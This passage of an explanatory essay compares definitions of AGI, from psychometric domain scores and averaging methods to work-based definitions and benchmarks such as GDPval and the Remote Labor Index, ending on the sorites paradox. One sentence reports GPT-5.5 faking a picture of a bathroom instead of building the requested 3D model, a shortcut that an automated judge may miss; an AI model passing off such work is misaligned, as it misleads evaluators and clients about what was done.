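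Burnell and colleagues also want to compare machines with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, instead of with adults skilled at each task. This can change a score considerably. Suppose one adult in ten can read piano music, and a machine reads it better than 40% of those who can. By the 2023 levels, the machine is not yet Competent. In the representative sample, it beats the 90% who can't read piano music and 40% of the rest, putting it at the 94th percentile. The difference would be much smaller for abilities that nearly everyone has, such as remembering a short list.

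The new framework describes three cases but does not define a profile that counts as AGI. A system below the human median in any faculty will probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median in all ten faculties will probably do well in many, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues think even the last case would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it.

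Scoring above the median in all ten abilities is a demanding standard. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (one half to the tenth power) would meet it. Abilities do tend to go together in people, but even if the scores were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about one person in eleven would meet it. Burnell and colleagues write that a system which lags behind humans in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, but if "lags behind" means "scores below the median", most people can't match it either.

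So far the framework is mostly a plan. The paper profiles three hypothetical systems because there are no good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and because many existing tests are public, so models may have been trained on the answers. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also launched a competition on the website Kaggle to build the missing tests.

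### The well-educated adult

Five months earlier, in October 2025, a group of 33 researchers had already produced scores. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defined AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The group included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims made for them.

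"A Definition of AGI" uses one educated person's abilities as the standard, not the combined knowledge of all educated people, so a system doesn't need the skills of both a surgeon and a translator. The paper bases its list of abilities on the **Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory**, which is named after three psychologists and now underlies most major intelligence tests. The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. For instance, if people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads are also good at mazes, the two tests may draw on one underlying ability. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow ones at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them, and the general factor *g* at the top.

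*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the psychometric literature, which has its own definition of the term. Hendrycks and colleagues do use that literature, deriving ten domains from its theory of broad abilities but leaving *g* out of the calculation. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a score of 100% signifies AGI.

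| Domain | A task of the kind tested | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a two-week trip around limited flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
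| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

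Each domain is divided into parts that are scored separately. Retrieval, for example, has 6 points for fluency and 4 for not making things up. One test question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. Neither model received any of the 4 points for not making things up.

The definition specifies tasks and gives examples rather than supplying an automatic test, and anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to publish different estimates, which readers can judge for themselves. This flexibility should keep the definition useful for longer than a fixed set of questions. But because a score depends partly on the grader's judgement, a contract that required 90% would also have to name the grader.

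These scores are out of date, since GPT-4 was released in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, but Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no others on the definition's website in August 2026. They had written in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, and without a newer score nobody can say how close that forecast came to being wrong. Reasoning has almost certainly improved. GPT-5 fell 3 points short of full marks in that domain, and 2 of those points were for induction, which includes finding the rule behind a visual puzzle. OpenAI's later models have become good at the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Whether long-term memory has improved is harder to guess, because the answer depends on what a grader accepts as memory.

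### The jagged profile

GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. In a person, that combination would suggest a neurological disorder. Researchers call this a **jagged profile**, meaning very high ability at some tasks and poor ability at others that people find easy. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that developers should measure jaggedness and publish the results. It can also appear between similar prompts. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes systems that do excellently on one prompt and are confidently wrong on another with slightly different wording. Users need to know how reliable a system is on their own task, and an overall score is a poor measure of that.

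Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers often use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses, which they call "capability contortions". A model that can't store memories can read an enormous amount of text at once, so users paste in everything it needs to know each time. A model that remembers facts unreliably can search the web. Both methods work up to a point, but in their view create an illusion of generality. Loading the whole background into every session, for example, takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks where context builds up over weeks.

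DeepMind's framework is more lenient about such aids. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their products work and the parts may be impossible to separate. They acknowledge that a model then appears to become more intelligent when someone gives it better software. A history test also no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the human participants the same tools.

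A model that writes notes to itself and reads them back the next day might therefore score well on memory under one framework and zero under the other. The stricter view makes sense if the aim is to measure what the model has learned. It seems arbitrary as a measure of what the system can do, since many competent people depend on a diary.

### How to turn ten scores into one

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points from ten domains, which is equivalent to tathe arithmetic mean of ten percentages, so a strong domain can make up for a weak one. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

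The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, penalizes low scores more heavily. For example, a hypothetical system might have these scores, in the order of the table above: 100%, 100%, 100%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%.

- **Arithmetic mean:** the scores add up to 600, and 600 ÷ 10 = 60%.
- **Geometric mean:** written as decimals, they multiply to 0.0008, whose tenth root is about 0.49, or 49%.

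A system that scores 50% in every domain has an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean of 50%. The jagged system is well ahead of it on the arithmetic mean, 60% to 50%, and slightly behind on the geometric mean, 49% to 50%. If the jagged system's memory score falls from 10% to zero, its arithmetic mean drops by one point, to 59%, but its geometric mean drops to zero because it is calculated by multiplying the scores together.

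Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary average on these grounds. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, and that a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. He uses a family of averages in which a number *p* sets how far strengths may offset weaknesses:

mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p), where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores.

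With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. With *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more and gives the invented system 36%. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
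| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(His arithmetic figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues report.) By this method, GPT-5 was about a quarter of the way to AGI, rather than more than halfway.

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which should make its geometric mean zero. The mean is 16% only because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. Replacing the zero with 1% instead, which would still be a terrible memory score, raises GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39% and its overall figure from 24% to about 36%. Nobody can measure a machine's memory precisely enough to tell one part in a million from one in a hundred, so the 24% reflects Fourati's choice of substitute as well as GPT-5's abilities.

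Fourati supports his figure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different scales can be close by coincidence. Later models also scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and no one concluded that they were 90% of the way to AGI.

His general complaint is still sound, because a total that barely changes when a system loses its memory is a poor measure of whether that system can replace a person's mind. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this without averaging. It sets a minimum for every family of abilities, and a system reaches a level only by meeting all of them. Many professional examinations work this way, and the method is easier to explain than a family of means. However, somebody must choose a pass mark for each family of abilities instead of one for the total.

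The choice of average may also explain why informed people disagree about the same machines. *On Jaggedness* (2026) reports that some people prefer to judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst, and that this preference is linked to their general view of its abilities. Judging AI by its failures amounts to using a very low *p*.

### Why the dispute vanishes at 100%

All of these averages equal 100% only when every domain is at 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues set AGI at 100%, so the choice of average affects how they measure progress towards AGI but not the point at which a system qualifies. Their definition is one of the few with a numerical threshold.

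A well-educated adult would probably fall short of a full score, which requires a good ear for rhythm and quick reactions as well as calculus. The knowledge questions range from the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride to the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this when they say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, which is more than having a college degree. Lowering the threshold to the score such adults actually get would fit the definition better, but someone would first have to test a sample of them. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. With a threshold below 100%, the choice of average would matter again, because a system could reach the threshold with many different combinations of scores.

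### Human tests and machine minds

A serious objection to defining general intelligence as a match for human abilities is that a test may not measure the same thing in a machine as it does in people. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. A short vocabulary test gives some indication of a person's wider abilities, because people who have learned many words tend to be good at reasoning as well. A language model has been trained on text containing nearly every word, so its vocabulary is little evidence of its other abilities.

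Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers would have to check whether psychological tests suit computers before using them. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that results may mislead if a test does not isolate the ability it is meant to measure, or if a model has already seen the questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this problem by testing each ability separately, so a huge vocabulary earns points only for knowledge, not reasoning. They advise graders to rephrase questions in case a model has memorised them, and they treat success on any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient for having the ability.

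The reply deals with cheating and shortcuts better than with the ten domains themselves. Psychologists found the domains by studying how *people* differ. If people who remember stories well also remember lists well, it is reasonable to group the two abilities and test the group with a few samples. Machines' abilities may not fall into the same groups. A model might recall stories perfectly and lists badly, and a few tests would then give a false picture of the domain. Researchers could examine this by testing many models and seeing which scores rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which various abilities of AI systems were closely related to the amount of computing power used in training. This suggests that machines' scores do rise together to some extent, though perhaps only because bigger models are better at most things.

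The objection is less damaging to a definition, though, than to a theory of how machines think. Someone who says that AGI must do whatever an educated adult can do may use any list that covers the adult's abilities, even if its headings don't correspond to anything inside the machine. But a few sample tasks per heading are then not enough, so the list has to be much longer.

### Two lists of ten

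Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and they say that other weights could be reasonable. The choice can greatly change the score of a system with uneven abilities. GPT-5's score of 57% would rise to 68% if knowledge, literacy and mathematics together carried half of the total weight, and fall to 32% if memory storage alone carried half. Equal weights are a fair default because nobody has justified unequal ones, but they are still a decision about how much each ability matters.

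The way a definition divides the mind into domains also affects how much each ability counts, though less visibly. Hendrycks and colleagues have three domains with "memory" in the name, which together make up 30% of the score. Burnell and colleagues have one faculty for memory and one for learning, and they put working memory under executive functions. They also make social cognition and metacognition whole faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues have no domain for metacognition and spread social cognition over several domains, with only 2 points for understanding what other people think. They give speed 10 points, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties and measure it separately, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

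Both groups started from the science of human cognition and listed ten items, but their lists differ. Psychology can help identify which abilities belong on such a list, but it has not produced one that everyone must accept. A system near the boundary could pass on one group's list and fail on the other's.

### Minds without bodies

The 2023 levels and the 2025 definition both leave out physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind rather than the limbs or sensors it works through. A good argument for this is that a person paralysed from the neck down is still generally intelligent, so it would be odd to deny the same of a machine because it has no hands.

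The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive and physical abilities separate so cleanly. People learn much of what they know about the world by handling things. A cook in an unfamiliar kitchen has to work out where things are kept and judge how hard to press on a tomato, and it isn't obvious where the thinking stops and the physical skill begins. The example of a paralysed person doesn't prove that the two are separate, because most paralysed people have moved about in the world before, and all of them have a body that feels and perceives.

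The frameworks don't cleanly separate cognitive abilities from physical ones. Morris and colleagues concede that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge for some cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill and touch, yet their visual tests include choosing the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, and their speed tests include moving a mouse. Burnell and colleagues include the control of a body or robot as part of "generation". Their first version doesn't cover touch, smell or the sense of temperature in any detail, though they note that a cooking robot could use all three.

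A definition of AGI can cover cognitive ability alone, but it then leaves unclear which abilities count as cognitive, as well as what level of performance is required. A machine that meets the definition may still be unable to do physical tasks such as making a cup of coffee.

### How general are people?

The last objection is to using human abilities as the standard. François Chollet agrees with his critics, Goldfeder and colleagues, that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. If they are right, a machine that matches a person in every domain has shown that its range is humanlike, not that it is general.

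Machines already have abilities that no list of human faculties covers. Burnell and colleagues mention perceiving with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and producing images directly. These don't count under a definition limited to human abilities. A machine could design drugs, forecast weather and run a power grid better than any human team and still score below 100% because it couldn't tell whether two invented words rhyme, just as a person would score below 100% for not knowing calculus.

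Defenders can accept all of this. They chose people as the standard because the comparison interests us and we know how to test people, and "as general as a human" is clear enough even if humans aren't very general. But then a score of 100% means only that a machine has matched human abilities on the test. There is no reason to expect its usefulness or dangers to change suddenly at that point, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that some types of powerful AI, such as one able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure, could arrive before or after AGI.

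## General intelligence as the ability to do paid work

Defining AGI by paid work removes the need for a list of mental abilities. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "intelligence" appears only in the term being defined, although The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) interpreted the definition as a plan to make machines smarter than people. To qualify, a system would have to compete with the whole workforce, not just with one well-educated adult.

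OpenAI hasn't kept to this wording. Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, wrote "automated" instead of "highly autonomous", and the company's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Altman, its chief executive, restated the mission in *Our principles* in April 2026 without defining AGI. The charter's version is the most exact of these, but anyone applying it must decide what almost every word means.

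### Most of what?

"Most" presumably means more than half, but it could refer to tasks, working hours, jobs or wages. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in five occupations, and a new AI system does some of their tasks better than they do.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Kinds of task | Tasks the system does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 20 | $30,000 | 30 | 27 |
| Translators | 5 | $50,000 | 20 | 18 |
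| Programmers | 10 | $100,000 | 20 | 12 |
| Care workers | 40 | $40,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Builders | 25 | $60,000 | 10 | 0 |

To keep the sums simple, we assume that everyone works the same hours and that each task within an occupation takes the same time and earns the same pay.

- **By tasks**, the system passes, with 61 out of 100.
- **By hours**, it fails. It does 90% of the clerks' and translators' work, 60% of the programmers' and 20% of the care workers', which comes to 36.5% of all hours.
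- **By wages**, it fails again. The workers earn $4.95 million in total, and the tasks it does better account for $1.685 million, or 34%.
- **By whole jobs**, it scores zero, because every occupation has some tasks that it can't do better.

The phrase "economically valuable" suggests measuring work by wages, but the charter doesn't specify this or whether "work" includes physical labour. If we exclude the care workers and builders, the system does 74% of the remaining work by wages and passes comfortably.

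### Better, cheaper and unsupervised

A system can "outperform" people by doing better work or by doing the same work for less money. The saving depends on how much checking the work needs, as Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, calculated for OpenAI. In their sample of professional tasks, a human expert took 404 minutes on average, at a cost of $361. GPT-5 did the tasks 474 times more cheaply. But an expert then needed 109 minutes, or $86, to check the result, and had to do the task from scratch if it wasn't good enough. The expected cost per task is therefore

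cost of the model + cost of checking + (1 − w) × cost of a human doing the task,

where w is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the human's. For GPT-5, w was 39%, so the expected cost was about $1 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307. The 474-fold saving had shrunk to a factor of 1.18. At these prices a model has to win about 24% of the time before it saves any money, and GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, would have made the work more expensive. The calculation doesn't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very high in some occupations.

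An expert who checks every piece of work also makes the system less autonomous. Human employees have managers too, so "highly autonomous" can't reasonably mean unsupervised, but the charter sets no limit on supervision. Instructions are a less obvious form of help. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Some of its success with the full prompts was therefore due to the people who wrote them.

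As with the levels of AGI, it matters which humans a system has to beat. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that company definitions could refer to the best person at a task, a randomly chosen person or an average one. The natural comparison for paid work is with the people paid to do it.

### A yardstick that moves

Even if everyone agreed to measure work by the wages paid for it, the measure would change as machines improved. When a machine can do a task cheaply, competition tends to push down the price of that task, which then makes up a smaller share of the economy's value.

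Suppose a system does 60% of all work by value, and so counts as AGI by the charter's definition. The price of that work then falls to a tenth of what it was, while people buy the same amount of it. For every $100 people used to spend on all work, they now spend $6 on the automated work and $40 on the rest. The system's share has fallen to 6/46, or 13%, so it no longer counts as AGI, although it is as capable as before.

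Some freelancers seem to be facing this price pressure. In a September 2026 survey for PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 28.7% of digital freelancers had received requests to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. The share of value doesn't have to fall, though, because people may buy much more of something when it gets cheaper. The Huxiu article *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) ("I dug through the freelance platforms' data and found that it is getting harder for ordinary people to earn extra money") reports that average revenue per generative-AI and creative contract on the freelance platform Upwork was 13% lower in early 2026 than a year before, but the number of contracts was up 90%, which implies that total revenue from them grew by about 65%. Those contracts pay people who work with AI, so they are only a rough guide to what happens when AI works alone. OpenAI's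 *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, even found that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

One remedy is to fix the list of work and its prices at some date, as statisticians do when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this with a set of freelance projects. Its "autoflation" figure is the percentage by which the total cost of the set falls if each project goes to the cheapest human or AI able to do it. If people charge $900 for one project and $100 for another, and an AI system can do only the second, for $10, the total drops from $1,000 to $910 and autoflation is 9%.

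Unless the list changes as machines improve, however, it gradually stops describing the economy. Two centuries ago, roughly 80% of the workforce was in agriculture, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, compared with a few percent today. Under a list fixed then, a fleet of driverless farm machines might now count as AGI. People moved into other work as machines took over farm work, and they will probably do so again. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, describes human and AI capabilities as co-evolving.

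### Jobs, tasks and hires

Nils Nilsson proposed an early version of this idea in 2005 as a standard for human-level AI. He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his proposal to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can perform acceptably.

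Nilsson's "acceptably" is an easier standard than OpenAI's "outperform", but he counted whole jobs, so the system in the invented economy would make no progress on his test. He also included physical work, listing housekeeping cleaners and roofers' helpers alongside computer programmers and financial examiners in slides for a 2008 lecture. MIRI considers his test more demanding than Goertzel's, which requires a robot to attend university and earn a degree.

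Surveys of AI researchers cover **high-level machine intelligence**, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe as machines outperforming humans at every task. Requiring every task avoids having to decide how many are enough, but a single task at which machines don't outperform humans can then delay the milestone. A separate question covers the "full automation of labor", for which the median forecast was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain that this milestone also requires businesses to deploy the machines. For their own report, published by the research organisation RAND, they define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work "at or above human level", so the systems need only match humans at that work.

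Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes a hiring test for it. In his "Economic Turing Test", as Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent passes for a particular job if an employer tries it out and decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. AI counts as transformative when agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This definition specifies both what "most" means and how to measure it. The $100 billion test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on also uses money, but it measures profits rather than wages. Employers would have more reason to judge carefully than the volunteers in a Turing test, because they would bear the consequences of a bad hire.

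Mann's test is closely related to a popular picture of AGI as a system that could fully replace a remote worker. This standard leaves out physical work but requires more than skill at separate tasks. A remote employee also has to remember what the team decided last month, ask when instructions are unclear, and notice when a project is going wrong.

### Testing machines on paid work

GDPval, a paper by Patwardhan and colleagues, introduced a test of the same name that covers 44 largely digital occupations in the nine biggest sectors of the US economy. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without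 being told which was which. The best model in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons.

Mazeika and colleagues published the Remote Labor Index the same month and got a very different result. They bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including product animations, architectural plans and musical arrangements. Evaluators compared each AI version with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI version as the commissioned work. The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

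Scores on both tests have risen since. In February, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the two tests with APEX-Agents, a test of tasks from banking, consulting and law. The Remote Labor Index score in the table comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reported results for newer models in July.

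| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | documents and spreadsheets | short written answers | video, images, audio and 3D models |
| Judges | human experts | an AI with a marking scheme | human evaluators |
| Best score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

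More recent models score in the middle of this range on another test of long professional tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%. Newer figures for GDPval mostly come from a variant that ranks models against each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives that model a rating of 1861, but the ranking includes no human, so the rating doesn't show how the model compares with a professional.

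### Why the scores disagree

The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rate on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, whereas on GDPval models did worse on longer tasks. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, even though its projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. Models could finish some coding that would take a person hours, but failed at music transcription that a skilled professional does quickly.

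The type of work is a better explanation. AI systems are much better at producing text than at producing video or 3D models, and GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. The Remote Labor Index also included only projects whose results an evaluator could inspect on a screen, so it contains more visual work than freelancing as a whole. Neither percentage is an estimate of the share of the economy that AI can take over.

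The test conditions changed too. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, agents had a budget of $30 per project and, according to Brand and Burnham, a time limit of one hour. By July they had up to 24 hours and at least $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent criticised each draft. These changes are sensible for finding out what a model can do, but they mean better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%.

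Results also depend on the judge. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, whereas human evaluators gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it. A judge had to open the 3D file to catch this.

Finally, the scores count ties as successes, but a tie doesn't obviously qualify as "outperforming" someone. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting scored 71% on GDPval, with 50% wins and 21% ties. On a strict reading of the charter, it fell just short of outperforming professionals on most of the tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins, did outperform them, so one could argue that it already meets the charter's standard for this set of tasks.

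Few people would conclude from this that GPT-5.2 Pro was AGI. The GDPval tasks are self-contained, so all the necessary information is supplied or available online, and none of them requires talking to a colleague. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with near-perfect scores on these tests would change jobs rather than eliminate them, with people spending less time doing the work and more time delegating and checking it.

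### Letting the market decide

A definition based on work is attractive because work is a large part of why people care about AGI. Governments and employees want to know whether machines will take over jobs, and they can learn little about that from a score on visual puzzles. The definition also largely avoids the problem of whether human tests suit machines, because a finished tax return is useful to the client in itself, not just as a sign of wider ability.

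Employers can also test a company's claims. If a developer announced a system that outperformed accountants, accounting firms would try it, and their hiring would eventually show whether the claim was true. Something like this may be happening to freelancers. Huxiu cites the data company Vollna, which counted over 2.2 million Upwork projects and found that postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Other causes could have contributed, but clients who stop paying for translation have presumably found a substitute they consider good enough.

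Clients will often accept a mediocre machine translation if it costs almost nothing, so machines can be adopted before they outperform people. More often, adoption lags behind what machines can do. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and how people use them.

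A definition of AGI based on work therefore has to specify whether machines must be doing most of the work or only be able to do it. The first version might not be met until decades after a capable system exists, too late for anyone who wanted a warning. Under the second, market data can't promptly show whether a system qualifies, so we again have to rely on tests such as GDPval.

### A thousand narrow machines

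The charter's definition also doesn't require any single system to be general. It uses the plural "systems", so a company might meet it with a thousand separate programs, each able to do only one job, that together outperform humans at most economically valuable work. These programs would transform the economy, but it would be odd to call them artificial *general* intelligence.

OpenAI could rule out a collection of narrow programs by requiring a single system to do all the work. But someone who chose the definition out of concern for AI's effects has little reason to want that requirement, since a translator who loses her job to a translation program is just as badly off whether or not the program can also do accounts.

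The difference between a general system and a set of narrow programs would matter once people moved into new kinds of work. A general system could learn the new jobs, whereas engineers would have to build another narrow program for each one. Engineers could find out which kind of machine they had by giving it a job that didn't exist when they built it and seeing how quickly it learned. This test is much closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than to OpenAI's.

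## Why no precise threshold follows from these definitions

Whether people define AGI by learning, human abilities or paid work, they still have to choose a cut-off. There are four separate difficulties, and more careful wording would remove only one of them.

### Four difficulties

Writers can remove ambiguity by saying which sense of AGI they mean. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares the DeepMind levels, the ten-domain definition and Chollet's measure of learning, and concludes that they measure three different quantities. It also tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests or learning, and could not be judged under the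 economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers. J. E. Aguilera Briones, who wrote the paper, did all the scoring, so others might reach different verdicts.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains in a 2026 essay why people could once ignore this ambiguity. If AI had progressed smoothly, say from the level of a preschooler to a PhD graduate, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But real systems are much better at some tasks than others, so they may meet one definition long before another.

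Even when everyone agrees on one definition of AGI, it remains vague. Suppose AGI must learn new games as efficiently as people do, and people need 30 practice rounds to play one game well. A model that needs 30,000 rounds clearly fails, and one that needs 30 clearly passes. A model that needs 45 is a borderline case, even though we know the exact number.

General intelligence also has many dimensions, and there is no agreed way to weight them. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) lists one proposal that measures a system's generality, the spread of tasks it can solve, separately from its capability, how difficult a task it can manage on average. One model might do 90 kinds of office task as well as a trainee, and another might do 50 kinds as well as an expert. Even if we measured both exactly, we couldn't tell which was closer to AGI without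 deciding how to weight generality against capability. Abilities may also conflict. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says that young children's minds are primed for fast, flexible learning, and that this has disadvantages elsewhere. If machines face similar trade-offs, no system can be best at everything, and someone has to decide which abilities matter more.

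People also disagree about which achievements the term should reward. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) attributes the lack of an agreed definition to conflicting political, social and ethical values. For example, a robot might keep an elderly man company, notice when he is unwell and calm him when he is confused. Relatives do much of this work unpaid, so a definition based on economically valuable work may give the robot little credit. Someone who thinks that caring for him takes more intelligence than bookkeeping understands the definition but disagrees with what it rewards. Experiments can show which abilities make a good bookkeeper, but not that bookkeeping matters more than care.

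### One more task

Vague words lead to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits it to Eubulides, a fourth-century BC philosopher. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that even a million grains are not a heap.

The puzzle requires a series with a clear case at each end and only slight differences between neighbours. For AGI, we can make a list of 1,000 tasks that covers everything people do, and imagine a series of systems, each of which can do one more task than the last. The argument is then:

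1. A system that can do none of the tasks is not AGI.
2. If a system that can do *n* of the tasks is not AGI, a system that can do *n* + 1 of them is not AGI either.
3. So a system that can do all 1,000 tasks is not AGI.

If adding one more task could never turn a system into AGI, nothing could ever be AGI. The argument also works in reverse. A system that can do everything is AGI, and losing the ability to do one task never changes that, so a system that can do nothing is AGI. These conclusions are absurd, and the same reasoning would show that nobody is tall, so the argument gives us no reason to think AGI is impossible. It does show that we can't consistently treat every task as too small to matter.

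Someone who follows Chollet could reject the second premise by saying that a system crosses a real boundary when it becomes able to learn whatever people can learn. That would work if the ability came all at once, but learning also improves by degrees, so we can restate the puzzle in terms of practice. If a model that needs 30,000 rounds to learn a game isn't AGI, one that needs 29,999 isn't either, and so on down to 30.

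### A hidden line, many lines or degrees

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the second premise. Timothy Williamson and other defenders of the *epistemic* theory say that it is false at one point. One particular task, perhaps the 731st, makes a system AGI, but nobody can know which. In Williamson's view, the way people use a word fixes its exact boundary, but in a way too complicated for us to work out. This preserves ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false.

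Even supporters of the epistemic theory admit that it is counterintuitive. It is especially hard to believe about "AGI", a term that researchers popularised only in this century and that people use in conflicting ways. If usage fixes the boundary, a change in usage could move it. Collins rejects Williamson's argument that vague words have precise boundaries in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*. Even if Williamson is right, nobody can find the boundary, so it can't help anyone decide whether a system is AGI.

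According to *supervaluationists*, there is no line until somebody draws one, and people could reasonably draw it in many places. A statement is true if it holds wherever they draw it, and false if it fails wherever they draw it. Suppose any cut-off from 600 to 900 tasks would be reasonable:

- A system that can do 500 tasks is not AGI, because it falls short of every reasonable cut-off.
- A system that can do 950 is AGI, because it passes them all.
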